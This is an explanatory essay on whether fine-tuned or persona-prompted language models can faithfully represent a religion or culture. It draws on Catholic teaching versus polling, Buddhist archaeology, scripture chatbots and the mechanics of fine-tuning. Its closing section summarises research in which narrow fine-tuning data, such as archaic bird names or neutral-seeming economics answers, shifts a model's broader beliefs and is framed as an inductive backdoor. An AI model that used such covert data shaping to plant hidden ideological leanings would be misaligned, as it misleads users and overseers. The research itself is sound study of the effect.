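# Validating claims that a fine-tuned model represents a culture or value tradition

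## What it means to say a model represents a culture or tradition

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and uses this to answer whatever a user types. Developers can change how a finished model answers by training it further on a smaller, chosen body of text (a corpus) or on sample answers. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the original model is called the base model. Persona prompting takes fewer resources because it leaves the model unchanged. The user instructs the model to answer as a member of some group. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example "Imagine you are a Chinese female teacher", followed by a survey question.

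People use both methods to get a model that represents a group. Some want a chatbot that advises believers from their own scriptures. Some want a national model that suits a country's values as well as its language. Social scientists want cheap stand-ins for survey respondents, and Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six models for this purpose on answers from the World Values Survey, a repeated questionnaire on values in many countries. In other designs, a general model draws on the output of several smaller ones, each trained on a different community's text, before it answers a contested question.

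Sooner or later somebody says that such a model "represents" Catholics, or Moroccans, or Confucian ethics. That sentence can mean at least four things:

- The model gives the content of the canon, meaning the texts that the tradition treats as authoritative.
- The model gives what recognised authorities (bishops, jurists, a council of elders) teach now.
- The model reproduces the spread of views among living members, with the minorities in it at their right size.
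- The model reasons about new cases as the tradition does.

Until the speaker picks one, nobody can check the claim, because evidence for one reading can be evidence against another.

### One question, several faithful answers

Catholic teaching on contraception is a useful case because it is written down and pollsters have measured what members think of it. In *Humanae Vitae*, a letter to the whole church, Paul VI (1968) ruled out any action before, during or after intercourse that is "specifically intended to prevent procreation". He allowed two practices that can look much like contraception from outside. A couple with good reasons for spacing births may have intercourse only on the infertile days of the cycle. A patient may also take a treatment that a bodily disease requires, even if it will foreseeably cause infertility, so long as nobody directly intends the infertility. The Holy See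 keeps the ban in the Catechism, its official summary of doctrine, which describes contraceptive acts as "intrinsically evil". In an editorial, the Archdiocese of Indianapolis (2026) still gave natural family planning as its example of an acceptable means.

The members mostly disagree. In February 2025 pollsters questioned 1,787 US Catholics for Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be ‘More Inclusive’* (2025), and 84% said that the church should allow Catholics to use birth control. Among those who go to Mass every week the figure was 72%, among the rest 90%. Nor is this an American peculiarity: the Catholic News Agency (2024) reported an earlier Pew survey of seven countries in which most Catholics in every one wanted the same, including 86% in Argentina. (Pew's wording is loose. The church already permits natural methods, so a stickler could answer yes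 without dissenting from anything. Probably few respondents had that in mind, given that over 90% of US Catholics have used condoms, according to federal survey data cited by Catholic World Report.)

A model that represents Catholic teaching would always answer no to Pew's question, which matches the views of at most 16% of American Catholics. A model that represents American Catholics' own views would answer yes 84% of the time, contradicting the encyclical each time. Better training data will not resolve this conflict, because the teaching and the members' views differ.

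The two models won't differ on every question, though. They should agree on what the Catholic Church teaches about the pill, since someone who wants the church to allow it presumably knows that it doesn't. Both models would pass a test made up only of such questions, so the result wouldn't show which model had been tested.

"The members' views" can also mean either individual members' answers or the spread of answers across the group. Suppose, for simplicity, that the remaining 16% in Pew's survey all said no. A model that always answers yes agrees with a randomly chosen Catholic 84% of the time. A model that reproduces the spread, by answering yes at random 84% of the time, agrees only about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). So a score that counts agreement with individuals ranks the model that never dissents above the one that dissents at the right rate. This matters because researchers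 usually report an alignment score, which Zhang and colleagues define as the average similarity between a model's answers under each persona and the answers of the corresponding people. Adding detail to the personas, such as age, class and schooling, helps only to the extent that the detail predicts the answer.

A model's accuracy also depends on who counts as a member. About three in ten US Catholics attend Mass weekly. Counting only them shrinks the majority on contraception but doesn't reverse it. It does reverse the result on whether the church should ordain women as priests, which Pew Research Center found 59% of all Catholics favour, compared with 41% of weekly attenders. Two developers could each build an accurate model of "Catholic opinion" and get opposite majorities on ordination because they defined membership differently.

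The canon and the current teaching are much closer here, at least if the canon includes encyclicals. If it includes only scripture, it lacks the specific rule, because the Bible doesn't mention the pill and Paul VI based the teaching on natural law "as illuminated and enriched by divine Revelation". A chatbot trained only on scripture would therefore have no statement of the rule in its training data.

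Even with the encyclical in its corpus, a model could state the doctrine accurately but misjudge how much weight it carries, because a text's standing can change while its wording stays the same. InfoVaticana's *Mons. Paglia states that Francis wanted to update Humanae Vitae* (2026) reports a claim by Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, former head of the Pontifical Academy for Life, that Pope Francis thought certain "updates" to the encyclical necessary. That is one prelate's recollection in a partisan outlet, and no change of doctrine followed. But according to Light of Truth, a theologian, Father Chiodi, has also argued in print that the teaching is "reformable doctrine", though he added that this doesn't entitle anyone to replace the church's idea with his own. The Archdiocese of Indianapolis editorial upholds the traditional teaching on sexuality, but it also notes that recent popes have argued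 against focusing exclusively on sexual sins.

Reasoning is the hardest of the four to check. Paul VI gave an argument for his ban on contraception. He wrote that the sexual act both unites the spouses and makes them capable of generating life, and that people may not break the connection between the two. He rejected the reply that a contraceptive act might be made good by a marriage that is fruitful as a whole. He also rejected the claim that contraception is the lesser evil, because nobody may do evil so that good will come of it. A model that has learned "the pill is forbidden" but not the argument will get the case wrong when a doctor prescribes the hormonal pill for a disease, because it will ignore the woman's reason for taking it.

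In vitro fertilisation (IVF) can make an even better test, since the encyclical does not discuss it. The church rejects IVF on the same principle, this time because conception happens without the sexual union. (Pew found that 83% of US Catholics favour allowing IVF.) A model with only the encyclical to draw on would have to derive the church's ruling from the principle. A model also trained on the church's other documents could recall the ruling, so a correct answer would not show whether it had reasoned. Testing for reasoning therefore requires cases that the training corpus does not settle.

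### Resembling a group and acting for it

A version of the same problem arises with parliaments, which can represent a population by resembling it or by acting on its behalf. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished these two kinds of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she called the first kind descriptive, and its standard is how accurate the resemblance is. She called the second substantive, and its standard is how well the results serve people's interests. Pitkin thought that people disagree about representation partly because they apply the standard for one kind to the other.

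A model can represent a group by answering as its members would or by acting on their behalf. A simulated survey respondent only needs to do the first. A model that a larger system consults on behalf of Catholics has a role closer to a lawyer's, and a lawyer doesn't need to resemble the client. The two kinds of representation can conflict, because a model that faithfully reproduces a group's answers will also reproduce its members' factual mistakes, which makes it a poor advocate for them.

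A developer who chooses "acting for" also has to choose a target, because theorists disagree about whether people's interests are what they say they want or something more objective. In the contraception case, both supporters and opponents of relaxing the church's rule can claim to be serving Catholics. Most surveyed Catholics say they want the rule relaxed, while Paul VI wrote that the church could never declare lawful what is unlawful, since that is "always opposed to the true good of man".

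Pitkin also distinguished symbolic representation, which depends on whether the represented accept the representative, and formal representation, which depends on how the representative got the position and whether anyone can take it away. A fine-tuned model usually has not been elected and faces no sanction. That may not disqualify it, since campaigning organisations also speak for people who never elected them, and theorists now count this as representation of a sort. Andrew Rehfeld, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also covers, argues that a representative is whoever the relevant audience accepts as one. If he is right, a company's customers could make its model a representative of Catholics by accepting it as one, even if no Catholic was consulted. The model could still represent Catholics badly, so users' acceptance of a model is not evidence that it is faithful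 to the people it is said to represent.

### A tradition as an argument

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives a reason to doubt that a tradition's authorities and members form two camps, each with its own answer. *After Virtue* (1981) defines a living tradition as "an historically extended, socially embodied argument", partly about the goods that make up the tradition itself. A later definition, which the book chapter *Alasdair MacIntyre’s Tradition-Constituted Inquiry* presents alongside the first, names two kinds of conflict, one with outside critics who reject the tradition's fundamental agreements and one among adherents over what those agreements mean. The argument starts from the authoritative texts. MacIntyre's example is a university, whose common life is partly a continuous argument about what a university is and ought to be. In a passage reproduced in Waggish's *Alasdair MacIntyre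 on Tradition*, he writes that traditions, "when vital, embody continuities of conflict".

If MacIntyre is right, disagreement is part of what a model has to represent, and a model that gives a single settled Catholic answer is incomplete even when the answer is correct. The history of *Humanae Vitae* supports this view. Paul VI wrote in the letter that the commission advising him, which included married couples, had not reached complete agreement, and that some of its proposals departed from the church's constant teaching. He rejected those proposals. People at the top of the church were still arguing while he drafted the text that a developer would now load into a corpus as the Catholic position.

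MacIntyre's adherents can argue, however, only because they already agree on a good deal, so a model that treated every doctrine as equally open would be as wrong as one that treated none as open. A model would need to reflect which questions are disputed, and by whom. The poll also recorded answers without reasons, so a model could match the 84% figure exactly without being able to give any reason a dissenting Catholic would offer. Finally, the account is not neutral in these disputes. Paul VI held that no member of the faithful could deny the church's competence to interpret the moral law, and a Catholic who agrees with him may well say that dissent from the teaching is a fact about Catholics but not part of Catholicism.

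Test designers have tended to leave out disagreement within a culture. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 cultural benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Most of the prominent ones treat culture as facts to recall or attitudes to survey, and one of the six recurring flaws the paper lists is assuming consensus where people disagree.

### Ways for a test, and a portrait, to go wrong

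Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when someone repeats it or rewords it without changing the meaning. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures what it is said to measure. If a model quotes the Catechism in reply to every version of a question about birth control, the test is extremely reliable. It may also be a valid test of whether the model knows the doctrine. But it is not a valid test of whether the model represents Catholics in the sense of resembling them, and repeating it would not make it valid.

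*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* points out that German has separate verbs for two meanings of the English "represent": *vertreten*, to act for someone, and *darstellen*, to portray something. Portraying people always means portraying them *as* something, which leaves room for distortion. A stereotype is a fixed picture of a group, applied to its members regardless of their individual differences. Most Catholics want the church to allow birth control, but this becomes a stereotype when a model gives the view to every Catholic persona, including weekly Mass-goers, 28% of whom did not say they held it. A caricature exaggerates the features that set a group apart from others. A Catholic persona that brings up the Pope when asked about mortgage rates is a caricature, even if everything it says about the Pope is accurate.

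### From the group to the test

Four steps separate a living group from the claim that a model represents it. First, some members of the group, seldom a random sample, write texts, and someone chooses which of these go into the corpus. Training then changes the model, perhaps as intended, or perhaps by teaching it little more than the group's vocabulary. Next, the model produces answers, which may depend on how the user words the question. Finally, a tester compares the answers with a standard, such as a passage of scripture, a bishop's ruling, a table of survey percentages, or the judgment of a few members.

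Each step needs its own evidence, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. If the corpus contains only what bishops wrote, even flawless training will produce only a model of what bishops wrote. If the tester then marks the answers against the Catechism, the model will score high, even though neither the corpus nor the test included the 84%.

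## What a group's texts reveal about its values

Nineteenth-century European scholars of religion studied the values of Buddhists and Zoroastrians mostly by reading their scriptures, often without meeting any Buddhists or Zoroastrians. Critics later called this habit textualism, meaning that it treats a tradition's authoritative texts as the measure of what its members believe, value and do. Their criticism matters to anyone building a corpus for a language model, partly because translations from that period are still among the easiest scriptures to download.

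### Religions reconstructed from their books

The biggest product of textualism is *Sacred Books of the East*, a set of English translations planned and edited by the Oxford philologist Friedrich Max Müller. Its 50 volumes appeared between 1879 and 1910. Müller left out the Jewish and Christian scriptures, which English readers already had. In his 1879 preface, he listed six other religions that claimed a foundation in sacred books and had preserved those books in manuscript. That test excluded traditions passed on only by word of mouth. Müller recognized this, writing that whatever the Celts and Slavs had possessed of this kind had mostly perished "beyond all hope of recovery".

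The *Sacred Books of the East* series gave 21 volumes to Vedic and Brahmanic texts, ten to Buddhism, eight to Zoroastrianism, four to Confucianism, and two each to Taoism, Islam and Jainism (a late addition), according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's article on the series. The Zoroastrians, a very small community, got four times as many volumes as the Muslims. The article attributes the selection partly to the size of the various canons, but more to Müller's interests and the setting of imperial Britain. The government's India Office helped pay for the series, according to Molendijk's study of the translations.

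Müller's own claim for the series was fairly modest. He wanted to give historians a sound basis for judging how "early religious thought" had developed, to the extent that surviving literary works still showed it. That doesn't cover what a farmer in Bihar did on a feast day. But readers took more from the project than Müller had promised. Wimbush (2010), in *Scriptures*, connects it with the "invention" of world religions, a scheme in which each religion has a set of scriptures at its centre. (He also credits it with treating other peoples' sacred books as comparable with Western ones, which was no small thing at the time.)

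Philip Almond's *The British Discovery of Buddhism* (1988) describes how the Victorians came to treat manuscripts that Europeans held and edited as the true Buddhism, and then judged living Buddhists to have declined from it. In *Orientalism and Religion* (1999), Richard King similarly argues that European scholars, relying on Sanskrit texts and the Brahmins who could read them, assembled Hinduism as a single religion with a philosophical core out of practices that many Indians had not thought of as one thing.

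Some of the translators saw a gap too. T. W. Rhys Davids, who translated Buddhist texts for Müller, worked from the Theravada Buddhist scriptures, which are in the ancient language Pali. He wrote that the Buddhism he found there differed from the Buddhism people generally knew, and was even "antagonistic to it". The remark appears in Eisel Mazard's 2014 essay in the journal *Arc*. Rhys Davids took the difference as a discovery about Buddhism, but a sceptic could equally take it as a reason to be cautious about relying on the scriptures.

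### What Buddhist monks did with their money

Gregory Schopen, a historian of Indian Buddhism, turned that scepticism into an argument in *Archaeology and Protestant Presuppositions in the Study of Indian Buddhism* (1991). When Europeans began studying Indian Buddhism, they had ruins, graves and inscriptions, which scholars can usually place and roughly date, and many of which were not meant to be read. They also had scriptures, but these survive only in late copies, scholars mostly cannot date them, and monks had edited them to teach an ideal. Schopen argues that anyone who wants to know what Buddhists actually did should start with the archaeology. Scholars started with the scriptures instead and, in his view, mistook "carefully contrived ideal paradigms" for history. Barbra Clayton quotes that phrase in her review of his collected papers, *Bones, Stones, and Buddhist Monks*.

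Money is the clearest case of a group's texts differing from its practice. The monastic rules that scholars relied on forbade monks and nuns from owning more than a few necessities. At Sanchi, a site in central India, donors paid for pieces of the stone railings around stupas (mounds that hold relics), and masons carved the donors' names on the stone. Schopen, in *The Lay Ownership of Monasteries and the Role of the Monk*, observes that many of these donors were monks and nuns, who identified themselves by home town exactly as lay donors did.

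Earlier scholars had read the same inscriptions. The account of Sanchi in Burgess's *Epigraphia Indica Vol 02* notes that many of the donors were monks and nuns. It concludes that they "must have obtained by begging" what they spent on the stonework, since the rules barred Buddhist ascetics from owning anything. The catalogue for another site, Bharhut, reproduced in The Indian Analyst's *North Indian Inscriptions*, counts 25 gifts by monks and 16 by nuns and supposes that they begged from relatives or acquaintances. But the catalogue also notes that no Bharhut inscription mentions such an arrangement, whereas Jain inscriptions at Mathura state that a lay person gave at a cleric's request.

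The stones don't exclude begging. They just give no reason to suppose it, and the only reason anyone had was the rule. The editors were using a rule to decide whether people had kept the rule. (A benchmark that marks a model's answers about a community against its canon makes the same move.)

In *Monastic Investment Bootstrapping*, Milligan (2019) estimated monks' and nuns' share of the funding at Sanchi from the volume of stone that each kind of donor paid for. Monks and nuns paid for about 90% of the stone in the middle of the first century BCE and 64% a generation later. These percentages are rough, because Milligan assumes that bigger stones cost more and his published totals don't match his averages, but the error would have to be very large for monks and nuns to have been minor donors.

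Donor counts also suggest that monks and nuns took a leading part in early Buddhist image worship. Schopen (1988), in *On Monks, Nuns and 'Vulgar' Practices*, went through the inscriptions site by site. At Sarnath, monastics gave 15 of the 22 early images with a named donor. At the Ajanta caves, monks gave 33 of the 36 images whose donor's status is clear. Among dated images from the Kushan period, in the early centuries CE, monks or nuns gave every one from the first dozen years, with a single doubtful exception. Monks were a small part of the population, so these proportions are hard to reconcile with the long-held scholarly view that image worship began among ordinary lay people and that learned monks reluctantly accepted it.

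Burial sites also provide evidence of a group's values. Schopen (1991), in *An Old Inscription from Amaravati and the Cult of the Local*, describes small stupas clustered around the main one, at least one of which contained burnt bones. One damaged inscription seems to name a "small shrine" of the mendicant monk Nagasena. Schopen argues from the grammar that the shrine was Nagasena's own, and that people thought of him as still inside it. According to John Powers's review of *Bones, Stones, and Buddhist Monks*, Schopen holds that such structures counted as persons in law and could own property. This care for the dead is hard to reconcile with earlier textbooks, which described monks as solitary ascetics who had cut their ties to family and society.

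But the scriptures did discuss burial. Schopen himself cites passages that instruct monks to build and worship stupas for dead colleagues, and a monastic code in which the Buddha has the stupas of elders lined up by seniority. *The Business Model of a Buddhist Monasticism* (Schopen, 2019) also finds at least one code that presents the monastic community as a corporation that owned property and was supposed to generate wealth. As Powers explains the argument, Western scholars had treated the Pali code as standard, though Schopen sees no evidence that any early Indian community used it. The code of another school, the Mulasarvastivada, was widely used.

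So the gap arose both because monks departed from the ideal their texts described and because scholars were reading the wrong monks' texts. A developer can fix the second problem, but not the first, by choosing a better corpus.

Schopen argues that scholars preferred the canon because they had absorbed the Reformation idea that true religion lies in scripture and custom is a later corruption. His title refers to this idea. David Gellner, in *The spaces of religion*, similarly regards the usual definitions of religion as secular versions of Abrahamic and especially Protestant positions. This claim about motive is hard to prove. Medieval Catholic scholars also spent their lives commenting on texts, and philologists have reasons unrelated to Protestantism for liking manuscripts. But Schopen's argument about the evidence doesn't depend on his claim about motive.

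### Replies on behalf of the texts

Clayton accepts much of this but denies that inscriptions represent everybody. Only people with something to spare could donate a cave or a statue, so inscriptions leave out the poor, just as scriptures do. Schopen also takes donors' titles, such as "knower of the Dhamma" (the Buddha's teaching), as evidence of high rank, but inscriptions can contain platitudes too, and these titles may have been polite conventions. Clayton argues that if textual scholars got a skewed picture by subordinating archaeology to the canon, subordinating the canon to archaeology would only skew it the other way.

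Donor lists cover a narrow range of conduct. They show that a monk paid for a railing, but not whether he was celibate, meditated or lost his temper. Powers quotes Schopen as finding no actual evidence that monks ever put the textual ideal into practice, even partly. That claim is much broader than the evidence from railings and statues can support.

For *Precept and Practice* (1971), Richard Gombrich did fieldwork in a village in the Sri Lankan highlands and compared the Buddhist canon with what people said and did. When asked about doctrine, the villagers gave answers close to the canon, saying that the Buddha is dead and cannot help anyone. But they made offerings to his statue with evident feeling, which fitted better with the Buddha being present. A model trained on the Pali canon might therefore predict quite well what these villagers would tell an interviewer, but quite badly what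 they would do. Whether it represents them depends on whether the developer meant their stated beliefs or their behaviour.

Mazard criticizes the opposite extreme, quoting the anthropologist Martin Southwold, who says that the results of fieldwork must be the canon of authentic Buddhism and calls the Buddhism of the written canon a minority tradition. Mazard replies that a text has authority over everyone who defers to it when somebody consults it, however few people read it. In rural Cambodia, for example, the monks of one temple looked up a ghost-feeding ritual in the scriptures, found no basis for it and dropped it. Other temples in the area kept it, and most Cambodians still accept it. A model trained on the canon would be right about the ritual at that temple but wrong about it at the neighbouring ones, while a model trained on fieldwork from shortly before the decision would have been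 wrong about that temple.

Some reformers treat the canon as the standard by which to judge what everyone else does. Luther appealed to scripture against the practice of his church, and in nineteenth-century Sri Lanka Anagarika Dharmapala promoted a modernised Buddhism in the name of the Buddha's own teaching. A researcher who discounts the canon in favour of what most members do sides against these reformers.

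Practice is also hard to interpret without the ideas behind it. The inscription "The gift of the Nun Yakhi from Vedisa" gives the donor's name but not what she hoped to get in return. To understand that, a reader needs the doctrine of merit, which holds that good acts bring benefits that the doer can pass on to others. Some inscriptions state a purpose, such as the happiness of all beings, but a reader still needs a text to understand how giving a stone railing could bring that about.

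Scholars of "lived religion" try to consider both by studying what believers do with what they have been taught. Robert Orsi's *The Madonna of 115th Street* (1985) describes Italian immigrants in Harlem who practiced their devotion to the Virgin Mary as much in the street and at home as in the parish. Meredith McGuire's *Lived Religion* (2008) describes people who combine prayer, healing and everyday ritual in their own ways, much of which no official account of their religion would list. Wilfred Cantwell Smith had reached a compatible view by studying scripture. In Wimbush's summary, Smith argued that no text is holy apart from what groups of people believe about it and do with it.

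Together, the replies support the view that the canon is evidence of what a tradition holds up as right and that it influences members who defer to it, but they do little to show that it records what members in general value or do. Of the four meanings of "represents", a corpus of scripture can directly support only the claim that a model conveys the content of the canon.

### How texts get into a corpus

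A training corpus has these problems and others of its own, because a text must pass several rounds of selection before a developer sees it.

A text survives only if someone writes it and others keep copying it. For most of history, most people could not write. Most surviving manuscripts of the Pali canon are little older than the late eighteenth century, so the canon exists today only because many generations of monks thought it worth copying. Texts that copyists lost interest in are gone, even if readers once valued them.

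If the corpus is to be in English, someone also has to translate the texts. Müller's *Sacred Books of the East*, a series of English translations, is out of copyright and, as Wimbush notes, almost all online. If a developer downloads the whole set to build a model of Asian religious values, 43% of the volumes, excluding the index, will be Brahmanic, 16% Zoroastrian and 4% Muslim. These proportions reflect Müller's interests as a Victorian editor, his sponsors and the translators he could recruit, rather than the religious makeup of Asia.

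The translations also vary in quality. Encyclopaedia Iranica calls the series' version of the Avesta, the Zoroastrian scripture, quite uneven. It is least satisfactory in the Gathas, a set of very old hymns, because scholars developed the comparative method needed to translate them only some seventy years later. A model trained on this version would learn some of the Victorian translators' guesses as Zoroastrian teaching.

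Other gaps exist because nobody bothered to write a practice down. Small stupas still cover the ashes of monks in Sri Lanka, and Gombrich, in *Case of the Missing Stupa*, assumes that the practice goes back to the beginnings of Buddhism. Yet the Pali monastic rules lack the provisions on stupas that one might expect. Gombrich thinks it would be extremely odd to infer from this that Theravada Buddhists were against stupas, and believes that Schopen, whom he is otherwise disputing, would agree. A language model lacks the background knowledge to rule out such an inference, because it learns from its corpus, where the customs a community takes most for granted may hardly appear.

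A rule is good evidence of what the rule-makers wanted, but poor evidence of how often people followed or broke it. People rarely forbid what nobody does or is tempted to do, so a rule against monks handling money may be a sign that some monks handled it. But a ban on murder does not show that murder was common. Learning how often people complied requires evidence from outside the rulebook, such as a donor list or a survey.

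Newer material such as sermons, news reports and social media posts includes living people, but only those who preach, make the news or like to post. Posts also reflect who uses the platform. People who follow their community's customs, find them unremarkable and never write about them are still missing from the corpus, as such people are from older manuscripts.

### Scripture chatbots

Developers have put this into practice, mostly in a hurry. Raihan Khan, then a 20-year-old student in Kolkata, announced QuranGPT on the first day of Ramadan in 2023, and traffic had crashed it when he woke seven hours later. Hundreds of thousands of people have used it since, according to Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?*, which also lists Gita GPT, Buddhabot and bots that imitate Martin Luther and the apostle Paul.

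The article describes the bots as "trained on religious texts", a phrase people use for at least three designs. The developer may have fine-tuned a model on the scripture. Or the program may use retrieval, which means it searches the scripture for passages that match the user's question and gives them to an unchanged model along with the question. Or the developer may only have written an instruction such as "answer according to the Gita", in which case the bot relies on whatever the base model already contained. All three can produce a fluent answer with a verse attached, so a user can't tell them apart by reading the answers.

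BuddhaBot, from a team at Kyoto University, has a clearer design than most. The original version, from 2021, used an older Google language model to retrieve a passage that matched the user's question from early Buddhist scripture, chiefly a collection called the *Sutta Nipata*. It could pick an unsuitable passage but could hardly invent one. A later version, BuddhaBot-Plus, adds an explanation in modern language written by an OpenAI model, so it can also explain a genuine passage badly.

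A Buddhist chatbot's choice of source deserves as much attention as its software. Most Japanese Buddhists belong to schools such as Pure Land, Zen and Nichiren, whose central scriptures are later than the earliest Buddhist texts. A bot that answers from the earliest texts may be a reasonable guide to early Buddhism, but using it to represent Buddhists in Kyoto repeats the Victorian preference for a religion's origins over what people came to believe afterwards.

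The case of Gita GPT is less clear, because more than one bot has used the name and Scientific American does not say whether any of them involved fine-tuning. It reports that some answers cited the Bhagavad Gita to condone killing, so long as the killer was protecting his dharma, or duty. These answers had some basis in the poem, where the god Krishna urges the warrior Arjuna to fight a battle against his own kinsmen because fighting is a warrior's duty. But they left out how Hindus have since interpreted the passage. Gandhi, for example, read the battle as an allegory of a struggle within the soul. If a corpus contains the verses without the commentaries, the model has to produce its own interpretation, which could easily be a literal one.

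When one of these bots quotes a real verse but gives it a reading that few members would accept, the problem is harder to catch than a made-up quotation, because the citation is correct. Critics often worry most about made-up quotations. The theologian Noreen Herzfeld warned in Scientific American that users could believe a model's inventions were really in the Quran or the New Testament. Such inventions are a serious fault, but anyone with a copy of the book can catch them.

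A good answer can be just as hard to interpret. During a software update, Khan saw some users' questions, including "Can I beat my wife?", and was pleased that QuranGPT had urged discussion and nonviolence. Muslims disagree about the relevant verse, and several well-known English translations, including the one in Müller's series, contain the words "beat them". The answer alone doesn't show whether it came from a Muslim reading of the verse or from the general caution that companies train into their models. If the base model gives the same answer without being given the Quran, the scripture probably contributed little beyond the citation.

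Jains disagree about which scriptures are authoritative. The two Jain volumes in *Sacred Books of the East* contain scriptures of the Shvetambara branch. The other main branch, the Digambaras, holds that the original canon was lost and does not accept those texts as authoritative. A developer who built a chatbot from those volumes and called it "Jain" would be taking the Shvetambara side, quite possibly without knowing about the disagreement.

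### What a developer can check before training

Developers can see much of this in the corpus itself if they record each document's author (including sex and office, where known), period, region, sect and genre. For a translation, they can also record the translator and the date of translation. Some entries will be guesses. For example, one of the Avesta's two translators in Müller's series dated the Gathas to between 1500 and 800 BCE, and the other came to prefer the first century CE, so an accurate record would give both dates or neither.

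The developer can then compare the totals with census, survey and fieldwork data on the group's membership. Suppose a Catholic corpus contains 1,000 documents of equal length, with 900 by clergy, 80 by lay men and 20 by lay women. Women are roughly half of all Catholics. To make lay women's writing half of the training text without collecting more, the developer would have to include each of their 20 documents 49 times. Women's share would then look right, but the model would still be trained on the opinions of only 20 women. When a group is nearly absent, the remedy is to collect more of its texts or narrow the claim.

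Documents should also be counted by genre, because genre affects what kind of fact a document can supply. Catechisms and monastic codes give rules, while account books, court cases, letters and advice columns are more likely to show what people did, as the donor lists at Sanchi do. A corpus of only rules can't support a claim about conduct, however many regions and centuries it covers.

It also helps to search the corpus for practices and opinions that other sources show exist in the group. For Cambodian Buddhism, the list might include the ghost-feeding ritual, with a note of whether the documents describe, defend or condemn it. For American Catholics, most of whom want the church to allow contraception, it would include their reasons for wanting this. If those reasons appear only in rebuttals, the model will have been trained only on opponents' accounts of the majority view.

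Comparing a corpus's writers with the group's membership can reveal that the corpus is unrepresentative more easily than it can confirm that it is representative. Even if the writers match the membership in age, sex and region, they may still answer the questions at issue differently from members who don't write. If the claim is only about the group's canon, this comparison doesn't matter, but the developer still has to state whose canon it is and whose translation was used.

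## What fine-tuning on a group's texts changes in a model

Fine-tuning on a group's texts changes a model, but it only trains the model to predict those texts better. Even when the texts cover the group's members, regions and genres fairly, the model can get much better at predicting them without changing its answers to moral questions. Those answers can also change for reasons that have little to do with what the group wrote.

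### How the training works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. During fine-tuning, a program goes through the corpus, compares these probabilities with the token that really follows, and computes a penalty called the loss:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave token xₜ given the tokens before it. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The program then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each of the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) would have reduced the loss, and adjusts each one by a small step. It repeats this batch by batch, often going through the whole corpus several times. If the corpus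 consists of questions and answers, developers usually count only the loss on the answers.

Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, so much of the work on communities and cultures uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's parameters are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

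If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries. With a "rank" r of 64, B has 4,096 rows and 64 columns, and A has 64 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have about 524,000 entries, or 3% as many as W. Their product has the same shape as W, and the constant α scales it. B starts as all zeros, so the model's behavior is unchanged at first. Training then changes A and B in small steps. The result is an adapter, a small file that a developer can attach to the model or remove. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a rank of 64 in *From Surveys to Narratives* to make ten adapters for each model, one per culture.

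### A lower loss without a change in values

The loss counts every token equally, and few tokens in a text express a value. Suppose that training on a passage from a sermon raises the probability of each of 20 tokens typical of the genre (forms of address, names of saints, verse numbers) from 0.1 to 0.5. This lowers the passage's total loss by 32.2 (using natural logarithms). Suppose the passage also contains one word that settles the moral point, "forbidden" as opposed to "allowed". Raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss by only another 0.6. If training instead lowered its probability to 0.1, so that the model predicted "allowed", the opposite of what the preacher taught, the total loss would still fall by 30.6.

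So a falling loss is good evidence that a model has picked up how a group writes and what it writes about, and weak evidence of anything further. (Training probably does push the decisive word the right way most of the time. The point is that the loss would look much the same if it hadn't.)

Like the loss, a reader's judgment can be misleading, because the outward marks of a culture are mostly vocabulary. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) tested a program that guesses the nationality of a story written by a language model. For every model tested, the program did much worse when the researchers masked words associated with particular cultures. The stories came from general models such as Llama 3.3, not models tuned on a community's writing, but a tuned model could also earn a reader's trust by using the right names and dishes.

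*The Echoes of Multilinguality* (Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova, 2024) suggests that when a model's survey answers change after fine-tuning, the content of the training text may not be the main reason. The researchers fine-tuned a small multilingual model, mT5, on 2,000 sentences at a time from the Bible, the Quran, Wikipedia or news articles. They then tested it in 13 languages on 237 World Values Survey questions, each rewritten as a sentence with a gap and two possible fillers. Scripture changed between 9% and 43% of the answers, depending on the languages. But Wikipedia and the news changed between 7% and 35%, and among the news sources the largest changes tended to come from Reuters, which the researchers had included as the politically neutral one. Within each test language, much the same answers changed whichever language the training text was in.

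The most likely explanation is that the model gave nearly equal probability to different answers on many questions, so almost any training changed some of its answers. The content of the texts did seem to have some effect on religious questions, where the sources' effects differed most. mT5 is also very small by current standards, and a larger model's answers may change less easily. Still, a developer who had trained only on the Quran and seen two fifths of the answers change could easily have attributed the change to the Quran's content.

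### A little text can cue a picture the model already has

Before anyone fine-tunes it, a general model has already been trained on a large amount of text by and about Catholics, Koreans and country music fans. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes pretrained models as able to simulate many personas, from which later training selects a helpful assistant as the default. Fine-tuning on a group's writing can select a different persona. The model then answers from what it had already learned about people who write that way, and the group's texts serve mainly to indicate which people to simulate.

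Betley and colleagues found an odd case of this in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025). According to Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, they trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it then behaved in general as if it were living in the nineteenth century. A list of bird names contains nothing else about that century, so the model must have learned the rest in its earlier training.

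Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, ran a more controlled version for politics. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had a language model answer each one from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position, in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on each set of answers, then asked it about other subjects. The right-leaning set moved the model rightward on most of these subjects, including criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning set moved it leftward. When asked simply what it thought about Black people, the right-leaning model attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences, a claim that none of the economics answers had made.

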